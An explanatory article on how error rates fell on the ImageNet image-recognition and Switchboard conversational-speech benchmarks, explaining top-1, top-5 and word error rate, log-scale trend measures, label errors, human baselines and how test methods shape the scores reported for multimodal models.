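# How Fast Benchmark Error Rates Fell in Vision, Speech and Language, and Whether the Trend Reaches Safety-Critical Levels

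## What do these benchmarks measure, and how is a fall in error counted?

Machine learning researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run on a new system to compare it with earlier ones. In image recognition, speech transcription and language understanding, the score can be stated as an error rate, the share of test items the system gets wrong. Published error rates on a few well-known tests go back a decade or more, so one can ask how fast error has fallen and whether the same pace would ever bring it to the levels that engineers demand of safety-critical systems, those whose failure could kill someone. The answers depend a good deal on what the tests contain and on how one counts a fall in error.

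A benchmark consists of a fixed set of items (photographs, recordings, questions), a reference label for each item, and a scoring rule. The reference label is the answer that the test counts as correct, and the scoring rule turns a system's answers into a single number. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark once a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way to compare methods. The practice goes back to the 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored common tasks in speech recognition and machine translation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how developers in these programs built their systems on public data but were scored on held-out data that the systems had not been trained on. A system that had only memorized its training examples would do badly.

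### What the tests contain

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and the ImageNet benchmark is the subset used in an annual contest from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,000 classes of object, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a system during development) and 100,000 for the final test. Some classes are everyday things such as strawberries, but 120 are breeds of dog, which many people could not tell apart. The organizers kept the labels of the final test images secret, so many researchers score their systems on the validation images, whose labels are public, and an "ImageNet error" in a research paper usually means the error on those images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which describes a well-known contest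 entry, uses the validation images for most of its experiments.

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Texas Instruments gathered about 2,400 calls among 543 speakers from all over the United States in 1990 and 1991 (Godfrey and Holliman, *Switchboard-1 Release 2*, 1993). A computerized operator prompted each caller, dialed a second person, gave the pair one of about 70 topics and recorded each side separately. Systems train on these calls and are usually tested on 20 previously unreleased Switchboard conversations and 20 from a companion collection called CallHome, in which the speakers chose their own subjects (Linguistic Data Consortium, *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts*, 2002). Conversation is hard to transcribe. Jurafsky and Martin observe in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) that people seem to speak more slowly and clearly when they read aloud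 or talk to a machine than when they talk to each other.

Language benchmarks vary more in form, but many of the prominent ones are multiple-choice exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best known, MMLU. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, each with four options. Students collected the questions from freely available sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. One of the easier questions asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). In the original setup, the system gave a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counted as its answer. A newer and much smaller exam, GPQA Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions. According to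 *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its makers kept only questions that two experts got right and that most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access.

### Three ways of counting mistakes

On a multiple-choice exam, the error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. Lucky guesses lower this rate. A system that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its error rate is 75% rather than 100%. A system that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest will have an error rate of about 30%, because it guesses a quarter of the remaining 40% correctly.

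Two measures of error are common for images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the system's first guess is not the correct label. Top-5 error is the share for which none of its first five guesses is correct. Top-5 error is useful because the ImageNet organizers recorded only one object per picture, as labeling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph labeled "strawberry" that also shows an apple. A system that answers "apple" is right about the picture but doesn't match the label, and five guesses let it name both fruits. Top-5 error can never exceed top-1 error, and the two can fall at different speeds. If top-1 error drops from 40% to 10% while top-5 error drops from 20% to 2%, the same systems have improved fourfold on one measure and tenfold on the other, so a trend that starts on one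 measure and ends on the other doesn't show how much they improved.

Speech needs a different rule, because a transcript can go wrong in several ways at once. The standard measure is word error rate, or WER. The scoring program lines up the system's transcript with the reference transcript, word by word, in whatever way requires the fewest corrections. It then counts the words that the system wrongly inserted, deleted or substituted:

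WER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ number of words in the reference transcript

In an invented example, the speaker said "we moved out to the lake house in the spring", and the system wrote "we moved to the late house in the early spring".

| Reference | we | moved | out | to | the | lake | house | in | the | | spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | we | moved | | to | the | late | house | in | the | early | spring |
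| Verdict | | | deletion | | | substitution | | | | insertion | |

There are three mistakes and ten words in the reference, so the WER is 30%. The divisor is the length of the reference, not of the system's output, so WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker said only "yes" and the system wrote "yes I guess so", three insertions over one reference word make a WER of 300%. A system that wrote nothing would get a better score, 100%.

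Word error rate (WER) depends a good deal on the scoring rules. Before counting errors, the scoring program usually standardizes both transcripts so that, for example, British and American spellings match. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) examines the rules for Switchboard. The official rules expand "I'm" into "I am" in both transcripts, so one correct word counts as two, and one mistake often does too. They also penalize a system for getting hesitations such as "um" wrong but not for leaving them out, which gives developers a reason to have the system skip them. When Faria and colleagues corrected the reference transcripts and left the output of six systems unchanged, the measured WER of all six fell.

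### Why falls in error go on a logarithmic scale

A system that improves from 90% to 99% correct gains nine percentage points, while one that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one, which is barely visible on an ordinary chart of accuracy. Yet both improvements divide the number of failures by ten, from 100 per 1,000 items to 10 and then from 10 to 1. Both also make the average stretch between failures ten times longer, so they are equal for the people affected by the failures.

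A logarithmic scale treats them as equal. It gives the same distance to every division by ten, which engineers call an order of magnitude. A fall from 10% error to 1% is one order of magnitude, and so is a fall from 1% to 0.1%. To compare tests that ran over different periods, one divides by the number of years and scales the result to ten:

orders of magnitude per decade = 10 × log₁₀(starting error ÷ final error) ÷ years between them

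Suppose the best error on some test fell from 24% to 6% in eight years. That is a factor of 4, or about 0.60 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 4). Dividing by 0.8 decades gives a rate of 0.75 orders of magnitude per decade. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes a little over 13 years, and going from 6% to 0.006%, three orders of magnitude, would take about 40 years. At one order of magnitude per decade, error halves about every three years, or shrinks by about a fifth each year.

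Measuring a fall in error as a ratio has advantages over using percentage points. For example, it mostly removes the effect of blind guessing on a four-option exam. If a system always guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions it cannot answer, guessing lowers the starting error and the final error by the same proportion, so the ratio does not change.

The formula uses only two measurements, so an unusually bad first result or an unusually good last one can change the answer a lot. It is also unstable on small tests when the error is near zero. On GPQA Diamond, where each question is worth half a percentage point, a system that goes from two wrong answers to one halves its error, a fall of 0.3 of an order of magnitude. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images allow much finer distinctions, at least in principle.

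### When the reference label is wrong

All of this assumes that the reference labels are right, but some are wrong. These are called label errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from a set of school arithmetic problems. The question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the reference answer is 2, so a system that answers 14 is marked wrong. Other questions have no right answer. One, from a set about photographs, asks whether a baby has socks on, but it is impossible to tell from the picture.

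Counting label errors requires its own rule. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets, then showed flagged items to five people each. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Speech transcripts can also be wrong. The first transcripts of the Switchboard calls had error rates above 10%, according to OpenSLR, a repository of speech data, and researchers at Mississippi State University later produced corrected ones.

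Wrong and ambiguous labels create a noise floor, a level below which the measured error reveals more about faults in the test than about the system. Suppose 30 items in a 1,000-item test have wrong labels. A system that answers those 30 correctly is marked wrong on all of them, so if it also makes 40 real mistakes elsewhere, its measured error is 7%. A later system that makes only 4 real mistakes has a measured error of 3.4%. The true error has fallen tenfold, but the published figure has only roughly halved. A log-scale chart of the published figures would show progress flattening out even though the true error was still falling.

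The word "floor" is slightly misleading because a system's measured error can fall below it. Labelers tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, and a system trained on their labels can learn to reproduce those mistakes. Its wrong answers are then marked correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models did this more than smaller ones. So a measured error below the noise floor may not be a real improvement.

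Researchers call a test saturated once the best systems all score near its practical ceiling, and they generally move on to a harder one. Vendrow and colleagues object that this leaves the last few percent unexamined. Developers attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and have little reason to find out which ones are real.

### Why the last few percent matter

For many purposes, small error rates don't matter. The stated aim of the ImageNet contest was to label photographs so that people could search for them, and a photo search that is wrong 3% of the time is still good because users can scroll past the occasional wrong picture. The same rate would be intolerable where one mistake can kill. A system that identifies one object per second with a 1% error rate makes 36 mistakes an hour on average. Aviation authorities count failures per hour of flight, and their limits for the most dangerous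 failures are many orders of magnitude lower.

An average error rate also counts all mistakes equally. The ImageNet organizers at first tried a measure that gave a smaller penalty for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a container ship. They dropped it because it ranked the competing systems in the same order as the simpler measures did. That is a fair reason if the purpose is to pick a winner, but it is not much help to someone who needs to know how often a system will mistake a dog for a ship. Word error rate has the same limitation, because dropping either "not" or "the" from a ten-word instruction counts as a 10% error. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers generally would like a measure that gives more weight to important words, but have found it hard to agree on one that works for every use.

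## How far has error on ImageNet fallen since 2012?

The winning top-5 error in the annual ImageNet contest fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 2.25% in 2017, when the contest ended. Top-1 error, which researchers kept measuring, fell from about 41% for a single network in 2012 to 9% in 2022, and seems to have changed little since.

The top-5 figures in the table below are for contest winners on the secret test images. The top-1 figures are for notable single networks on the public validation images. The last column shows any images those networks were trained on besides ImageNet's own 1.2 million.

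| Year | Contest winner | Top-5 error | Single network | Top-1 error | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | – | – | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) | AlexNet | 40.7% | none |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% (11.2% with extra data) | – | – | – |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | VGG | 24.4% | none |
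| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | ResNet-152 | 19.4% | none |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | ResNeXt-101 | 19.1% | none |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | SENet-154 | 17.3% | none |
| 2018 | (no contest) | – | AmoebaNet-C | 16.5% | none |
| 2018 | – | – | ResNeXt-101, wider version | 14.6% | about 1 billion |
| 2019 | – | – | EfficientNet-L2 | 12.6% | 300 million |
| 2020 | – | – | ViT-H/14 | 11.45% | 300 million |
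| 2021 | – | – | ViT-G/14 | 9.55% | about 3 billion |
| 2022 | – | – | CoCa | 9.0% | nearly 5 billion |
| 2023 | – | – | BASIC-L | 8.9% | several billion |

The contest results up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest. They changed 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest. However, the new classes don't explain the drop, because AlexNet also had a much lower error than the 2010 winner on the 2010 images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports a top-5 error of 17.0% for AlexNet on those images, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner.

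The 15.3% error often given for AlexNet belongs to a second entry, which also learned from ImageNet photographs outside the contest's training set. Most winning entries were ensembles, which average the answers of several networks and usually have lower error than any one of them. The best single ResNet had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images, while the ensemble of six that won in 2015 had an error of 3.57% on the test images.

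### What caused the large drops

Before 2012, the best systems relied on features that researchers designed by hand, such as summaries of edge directions in each part of a picture. A fairly simple statistical method then learned to sort these summaries into classes. AlexNet learned its features directly from the pixels. It was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image, passes the results to further layers of filters, and adjusts all the filters during training to reduce its mistakes. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once, made it practical to train the network on 1.2 million photographs. The team also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

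The runner-up in 2012 still used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%, no better than the 25.8% that won in 2011. The older approach seems to have stalled just as convolutional networks arrived. By 2013 the vast majority of teams had switched to them, and the winner, Clarifai, averaged several large ones.

The winning error nearly halved from 2013 to 2014, mainly because networks became deeper. AlexNet had eight layers with trainable weights, whereas the two leading entries of 2014, GoogLeNet and VGG, had about 20. GoogLeNet included layers that compress the data passing through it, which allowed it to be both deeper and wider without much more computation.

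Adding layers alone soon stopped reducing error. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers. The deeper one had the higher top-1 error, 28.5% against 27.9%. It also had higher error on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. This was surprising because a 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one if its extra layers pass their input along unchanged. Training failed to find that solution or a better one.

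Their remedy was the residual connection, a shortcut that adds the input of a block of layers to its output. To leave the input unchanged, the layers only have to learn to output zero, which He and colleagues expected to be easier than learning to copy it. With these shortcuts, and no extra parameters, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%, while that of the 18-layer network stayed at 27.9%. A 152-layer network with the same shortcuts was more accurate still and needed less computation than VGG. But on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny pictures, a 1,202-layer network had a higher error than a 110-layer one (7.9% against 6.4%), probably because it was too large for so little data.

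The last two contests brought smaller improvements. The team Trimps-Soushen won in 2016, mostly by combining existing designs. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) describes the 2017 winner, which added a small module to existing networks. Each layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, which are maps of where a learned pattern appears in the image. The module averages each channel over the whole image and uses these averages to set each channel's weight. Adding it to a 50-layer ResNet cut top-5 error from 7.48% to 6.62% with almost no extra computation.

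After 2017 the record depended on pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large outside collection and then trains further on ImageNet. In 2012 and 2013, extra images had lowered the winning teams' top-5 error by about a point or less. In 2018, Facebook researchers used a far larger collection, pretraining a ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet, on about a billion Instagram photographs with hashtags as rough labels instead of hand labeling. The ResNeXt reached a top-1 error of 14.6%, compared with 16.5% for the best network at the time trained only on ImageNet. A year later Google had one network guess labels for 300 million unlabeled images and used those labels to train a larger network, EfficientNet-L2.

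Transformers, a type of network first developed for language, reached the top of the ranking in 2020 with Google's Vision Transformer ("ViT" in the table). It cuts an image into square patches and, at every layer, updates each patch using information from all the others. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighborhood, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, while a transformer has to learn this from examples. ViT's developers found that it did slightly worse than ResNets of similar size when trained only on ImageNet, but better after pretraining on hundreds of millions of images. CoCa, another Google transformer, was trained on images with class labels and images with captions from the web.

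The contribution of transformers to the fall in error is hard to measure. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, an online ranking of models, lists a convolutional network at 88.62% accuracy and a transformer at 88.63%, both pretrained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The two differ in size, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that data and scale mattered more than the type of network. Better training methods also helped. Codesota lists the same 50-layer ResNet design at both 76.15% and 80.40%, and the difference comes mainly from how the networks were trained.

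The later top-1 results are not comparable with the earlier ones because the later systems trained on extra data. The contest measured how well a system could learn from a fixed set of 1.2 million photographs. A score from 2022 also reflects how many images a company could collect, and Google has not released the main collection behind CoCa, so outsiders can't repeat the result. A web-scale collection may also contain copies of the test images, which came from Flickr and search engines, though developers usually try to remove duplicates. One of the best systems that used only ImageNet was Facebook's masked autoencoder of 2021, which learned partly by filling in hidden patches of the training images. Its error was 12.2%, a 3.3-fold fall since AlexNet, compared with a 4.5-fold fall for CoCa.

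### Why attention moved from top-5 to top-1

From 2012 the contest organizers used only top-5 error, but by 2017 there was little of it left to reduce. The 2018 ResNeXt had a top-5 error of 2.4% on the validation images, or about 1,200 images, and a top-1 error of 14.6%, or about 7,300. Top-1 error therefore leaves more room to tell good systems apart. When the contest ended, researchers also lost the official measure and the yearly chance to score systems on the secret test images. They settled on top-1 accuracy on the validation images, and Codesota calls top-5 "essentially solved since 2018".

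The change made photographs with several objects a bigger problem again. Even when GoogLeNet could make five guesses, these photographs accounted for about a quarter of the errors that Russakovsky and colleagues examined.

Top-1 error has fallen much more slowly than top-5 error. *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), a survey, gives a single AlexNet's validation errors as 18.2% (top-5) and 40.7% (top-1). Six years after AlexNet, AmoebaNet-C, also without extra data, had errors of 3.5% and 16.5%. Top-5 error fell by a factor of about five, and top-1 error by a factor of about two and a half.

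### Has anything clearly beaten 91%?

Error on ImageNet has probably not fallen much since 2021. CoCa reached 91.0% accuracy in 2022. Two models from Google came within about a tenth of a percentage point of that, or about 50 of the 50,000 validation images: CoAtNet-7 in 2021, which mixed convolution with attention, and a "model soup" in 2022, which averaged the parameters of several trained networks. In 2023 Google researchers reported 91.1% for BASIC-L after changing the algorithm that adjusts its parameters.

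Codesota's ranking, last updated in May 2026, still puts CoCa first and ViT-G/14 second. The ranking is weak evidence on its own because it covers only 22 models and leaves out the BASIC-L result. But when Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) needed a strong ImageNet classifier for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they still chose a transformer from 2023, EVA-02, as the best model in a widely used software library. Codesota lists EVA-02 at 90.06% accuracy.

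The 91.33% accuracy that Volkov and colleagues report for EVA-02 on the original labels is not a new record, because they scored the models under easier rules. They left out 1,886 images that they judged to show no object from any of the 1,000 classes, and they accepted either name where two classes mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

Companies now have less reason to compete on ImageNet than they did in 2015, so image recognition may still be improving even if the record is flat. Label errors may also be hiding some progress.

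### How well people do

The usual figure for human performance, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 at an average of about one a minute, though some dog breeds and bird species took several minutes. GoogLeNet had an error of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator practiced on only 100 images, labeled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of this person's mistakes came from not noticing that the right class was on the list.

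People and machines made different kinds of errors. Failing to distinguish similar animals or make other fine distinctions caused 37% of the first annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects caused 21% of GoogLeNet's errors, while the annotator never missed an object because it was small. GoogLeNet also had trouble with photo filters, drawings and toys. The two human annotators tended to make different mistakes from each other. On 204 images that both labeled, at least one was right 97.6% of the time, so their combined error would have been 2.4% if they could always pick the better answer.

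People without practice do much worse. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five staff members and friends tried the task with no time limit. With five guesses per image, they got between 74% and 89% right, and the median was 81%. AI Impacts concludes that machines passed untrained people in 2012 and trained people in 2015. The 2012 date fits the evidence, since AlexNet's error was far below the untrained median of 19%, although five acquaintances are not a representative sample. The 2015 date is less certain. The trained annotator's 5.1% error was measured on 1,500 images, which gives a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. The first systems to beat it had errors between 4% and 5%, so they had not clearly overtaken even this one annotator.

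*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar et al., 2020), a more careful study, puts the point at which models matched people about five years later. The experiment took a year and tested five trained people. It accepted any correct label for an image, so neither people nor models lost points for naming a second object that was there. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 classes that are objects rather than animals, people were still about four percentage points more accurate than the best model, so much of the models' advantage on ImageNet comes from recognizing kinds of dogs and birds.

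### Where general models stand

The systems in the table are image classifiers, and nearly all trained on ImageNet's own labels. General models that accept both text and pictures do much worse on this test. Volkov and colleagues measured 72.5% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the original labels, 71.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and 69.5% for Google's Gemma 4. GPT-5.4's error of 27.5% is about three times that of EVA-02 on the same images, and higher than VGG's in 2014.

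However, the score depends heavily on how the model is asked. Volkov and colleagues did not give the models the list of classes. Their prompt included a few examples to show how specific the answer should be, and the model named what it saw in its own words. A separate program then converted the answer into numbers that represent its meaning and picked the closest class name. This can turn a reasonable answer into a wrong one. "Seagull", for instance, is not an ImageNet class, so the program has to match it to a different class name.

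The same group tested how much these choices matter in an earlier paper, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). They used 31,250 images from 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 70.9% without a list of classes and 75.4% with all 1,000 class names in the prompt. About 5% of its answers were still not on the list. When the researchers matched these answers to the nearest class name instead of marking them wrong, the score rose to 76.4%.

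The list does not help every model. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 62.0% without the list and 43.4% with it, partly because more than a quarter of its answers were not on the list. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored higher when it answered with the class's name (74.2%) than with its number (70.2%). Grouping the images by class had a larger effect. When Kisel and colleagues sent ten images at a time, GPT-4o scored 75.8% with the classes mixed and 86.0% when all ten came from one class, because it tended to give the whole group the same label.

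The models score far higher on multiple-choice questions than when they must choose from all 1,000 classes. GPT-4o scored 74.7% with all 1,000 classes. On the same images, it scored 99.6% when it chose among four options with three random wrong answers, and 90.7% when the wrong answers were classes that EVA-02 often confuses with the right one. The same model's "ImageNet error" can therefore be 0.4% or 25%, so a published score means little without a description of the test method.

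The specialized systems also benefit from training on ImageNet's labels, and their lead narrows when those labels are corrected. But the lead is too large to be explained by prompt wording alone. If the list of classes helped GPT-5.4 as much as it helped GPT-4o, GPT-5.4's score would rise to about 78%, still well below EVA-02's.

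## How far has error on conversational speech fallen?

The best word error rate (WER) on Switchboard telephone conversations fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 4.3% in 2021. Most of the drop came after 2011, when neural networks began to replace older statistical models. Progress on the test largely stopped after 2021, because the best systems' transcripts differed from the reference transcripts about as rarely as those of careful people. Researchers have since switched to other recordings, and the new scores don't continue the Switchboard trend.

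Most figures below are for the usual test set, from 2000. It contains Switchboard calls between strangers and CallHome calls between friends or relatives.

| Year | Developer | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER | On the 2000 test set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | about 43% | – | no |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | – | yes |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | – | no |
| early 2010s | several groups (early deep networks) | 12–14% | 19–26% | yes |
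| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% | yes |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | – | yes |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% | – | yes |
| early 2017 | Microsoft (revised result) | 5.8% | 11.0% | yes |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | yes |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | – | yes |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% | yes |

The figures up to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The 1995 and 2004 figures were measured on other telephone conversations, so they show the direction of progress but not its exact size. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) allows a rough check by reporting a WER of 5.2% for IBM's 2021 system on what appears to be the 2004 test set, about a third of the 15.2% achieved by the winning system in 2004.

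A reasonable estimate of the best WER in 2012, the year of AlexNet, is about 14%. The early deep networks from other groups that Saon and colleagues listed in 2015 had WERs between 12.6% and 15.0%. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) also puts the WER of "just a few years ago" at 14%. If that estimate is right, error fell a little over threefold from 2012 to 2021, much like top-1 error among networks trained only on ImageNet.

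### What lowered the error

Until about 2011, a speech recognizer had two main parts. The acoustic model scored how well each slice of sound, about 25 milliseconds long, matched each of several thousand speech sounds. It represented each speech sound with a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell curves fitted to recorded examples. The language model estimated how likely each sequence of words was. The system then searched for the transcript with the best combined score. IBM's 2004 system was close to the best this approach achieved.

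In 2011 Microsoft researchers showed that a deep neural network made a much better acoustic model than a Gaussian mixture. Other groups soon reached error rates of 12–14% with systems far simpler than IBM's 2004 system. Saon and colleagues suspect that networks make better use of the training data. A Gaussian mixture learns each sound mainly from that sound's own examples, while a network learns from all the examples together. With Gaussian mixtures, IBM had seen no benefit from distinguishing more than about 10,000 categories of sound, but its 2015 networks distinguished 32,000.

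IBM's 2015 system reached a word error rate of 8.0% on Switchboard through several modest gains. The best of its three acoustic networks had an error rate of 9.9%. Averaging the scores of all three lowered this to 9.4%, and training two of them together lowered it to 9.3%. A language model with a larger table of word sequences brought the error to 8.8%, and adding more sophisticated language models, including neural networks, brought it to 8.0%.

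The language models improved further when researchers adopted recurrent networks. The standard language model of the time predicted each word from the three before it, whereas a recurrent network carries forward a summary of all the words it has processed. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system in which a simpler system first proposed up to 500 candidate transcripts for each stretch of speech. Recurrent networks then rescored them, some processing the words forward and others backward. Microsoft trained these networks first on a mixture of web text and conversations, and then on conversations alone.

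Microsoft also combined many acoustic models. Some were convolutional networks based on VGG and ResNet, the image classifiers from the ImageNet contest, and others were recurrent. Networks with different designs tend to make different mistakes, so combining their outputs can correct some of the errors. The best of the four model types that Xiong and colleagues compared had a WER of 8.5% on its own, and the full system reached 5.8%.

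The two records of 2017 came from further improvements of the same kind. IBM combined three acoustic models. Its largest acoustic gain came from giving one network two different numerical descriptions of the sound, which cut that network's WER from 7.7% to 7.2%. Microsoft added another type of acoustic network and let its language model use all of the preceding conversation to adapt to the topic. These changes cut Microsoft's error rate by about 12%, to 5.1%.

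By 2021 IBM had switched to encoder-decoder models, which turn speech into text with a single network. The encoder turns the recording into a sequence of numerical vectors. The decoder writes the transcript one piece of a word at a time, giving most weight at each step to the relevant part of the recording. One such network reached 4.7% error without a separate language model, which was better than Microsoft's large combination of 2017. Adding separate language models reduced the error to 4.5%, and combining four networks reduced it to 4.3%. The four together could transcribe an hour of speech in about 24 minutes on one graphics processor.

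More recorded speech doesn't explain this progress, at least after 2015. IBM's systems of 2015, 2017 and 2021 all learned from about 2,000 hours of telephone conversations. With only 300 hours, Tüske and colleagues got error rates of 5.0% on Switchboard and 10.0% on CallHome, better than IBM's 2017 system. These results therefore reflect improvements in method more clearly than the later ImageNet results, which came from ever larger collections of outside images.

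### How accurate are human transcribers?

For years researchers cited a human WER of 4% on conversational speech. Xiong and colleagues traced the number to a "personal communication" mentioned in an older paper, and measured human error themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription vendor every week. One week the researchers added the test set to the batch without comment, so that the transcribers would give it their usual effort. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the transcript.

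The vendor's transcripts had a WER of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had 5.8% and 11.0%, and the company announced that it had reached human parity. The margin on Switchboard was a tenth of a percentage point, or about 21 words out of the roughly 21,400 in that half of the test.

IBM's researchers thought 5.9% was rather high and commissioned their own measurement from Appen, a company that supplies transcripts and speech data. Appen chose transcribers who had done well on earlier projects and taught them the official transcription guidelines. Three worked independently, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked their work. The first pass took 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio and involved listening three or four times. The check took nearly two hours more.

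| Transcriber | Switchboard, first pass | Switchboard, after check | CallHome, first pass | CallHome, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appen 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Appen 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Appen 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's vendor | – | 5.9% | – | 11.3% |

IBM adopted the best transcriber's error rates as its human figures: 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. The three transcribers averaged 5.3% and 7.4% after checking.

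A transcriber's effort affects the error rate because conversation is full of short, indistinct words that are easy to miss on a first hearing. Saon and colleagues attribute the large gap on CallHome mainly to Microsoft's vendor leaving out many more words than IBM's best transcriber did. Even that transcriber often dropped "I" and "and", and mixed up "is" and "was". Ten of this person's CallHome errors came from a single name, which was "Bentsy" in one transcript and "Benji" in the other.

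Some of these errors reflect transcription conventions. The most common mistake in the best human transcripts was mixing up "oh" and a hesitation sound, which hardly affects the meaning. A transcriber who knows how the reference transcripts treat such sounds will score better than one who hears equally well but follows another style. A machine can learn these conventions from thousands of hours of training transcripts.

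More careful transcripts also agreed more closely on another telephone test set. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which extremely careful transcripts of the same speech differed by 4.1% to 4.5%, while quick ones differed by 9.6%.

The date when machines reached parity with people depends on which transcribers they are compared with. Microsoft's system matched the vendor on both halves of the test by early 2017. Machines matched IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard later that year, but not on CallHome until 2021. The vendor is the fairer comparison for a company deciding whether to replace ordinary commercial transcription. The careful transcribers are a better guide to how much error is avoidable, and their results show that a good deal of the machines' error on CallHome in 2017 could have been avoided.

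### Did IBM's 2021 system beat people?

IBM's 4.3% is clearly below the best human error rate on Switchboard, but Tüske and colleagues do not conclude that their system transcribes better than people. They note that most of the test speakers also appear in the training data. In their 2017 paper, Saon and colleagues counted 36 of 40, some in as many as eight training conversations. The calls are different, but a system that has already heard an hour of a person's voice has an advantage it would not have with a new caller.

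The 2021 team also tuned its search settings, including how much weight each model gets and how strongly the system favors longer transcripts, on the same test set that it used for the headline result. This makes the score look somewhat better than it would on fresh recordings. The researchers also suspect that the 5.1% estimate of human error may be too high.

Results on other telephone test sets support the cautious reading. IBM had human error estimates for three of them, from 2002, 2003 and 2004.

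| Test set | IBM's 2021 system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| CallHome, 2000 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2002 test | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 2003 test | 7.2% and 5.9% (two parts) | 4.5% |
| 2004 test | 5.2% | 4.7% |

The machine made fewer errors than people only on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test, which developers had used most heavily. Its accuracy was close to theirs on the 2002 and 2004 tests and clearly worse on the 2003 test. Overall, the best systems of 2021 were about as accurate as careful transcribers on some American telephone calls and somewhat less accurate on others.

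### What replaced Switchboard

Tüske and colleagues described their result as practically the limit of the benchmark. Few people would try to go further, because the reference transcripts contain mistakes, as Faria and colleagues showed by correcting them. A new system that scored 3.9% might recognize speech more accurately, or it might only be better at predicting what the original transcribers wrote.

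Researchers also had more useful problems to work on. When Microsoft announced its 5.1% result, it said speech recognition still did worse than people on several problems, including noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech, and languages with little training data. Switchboard measures none of these because its recordings are of American callers speaking into telephone handsets.

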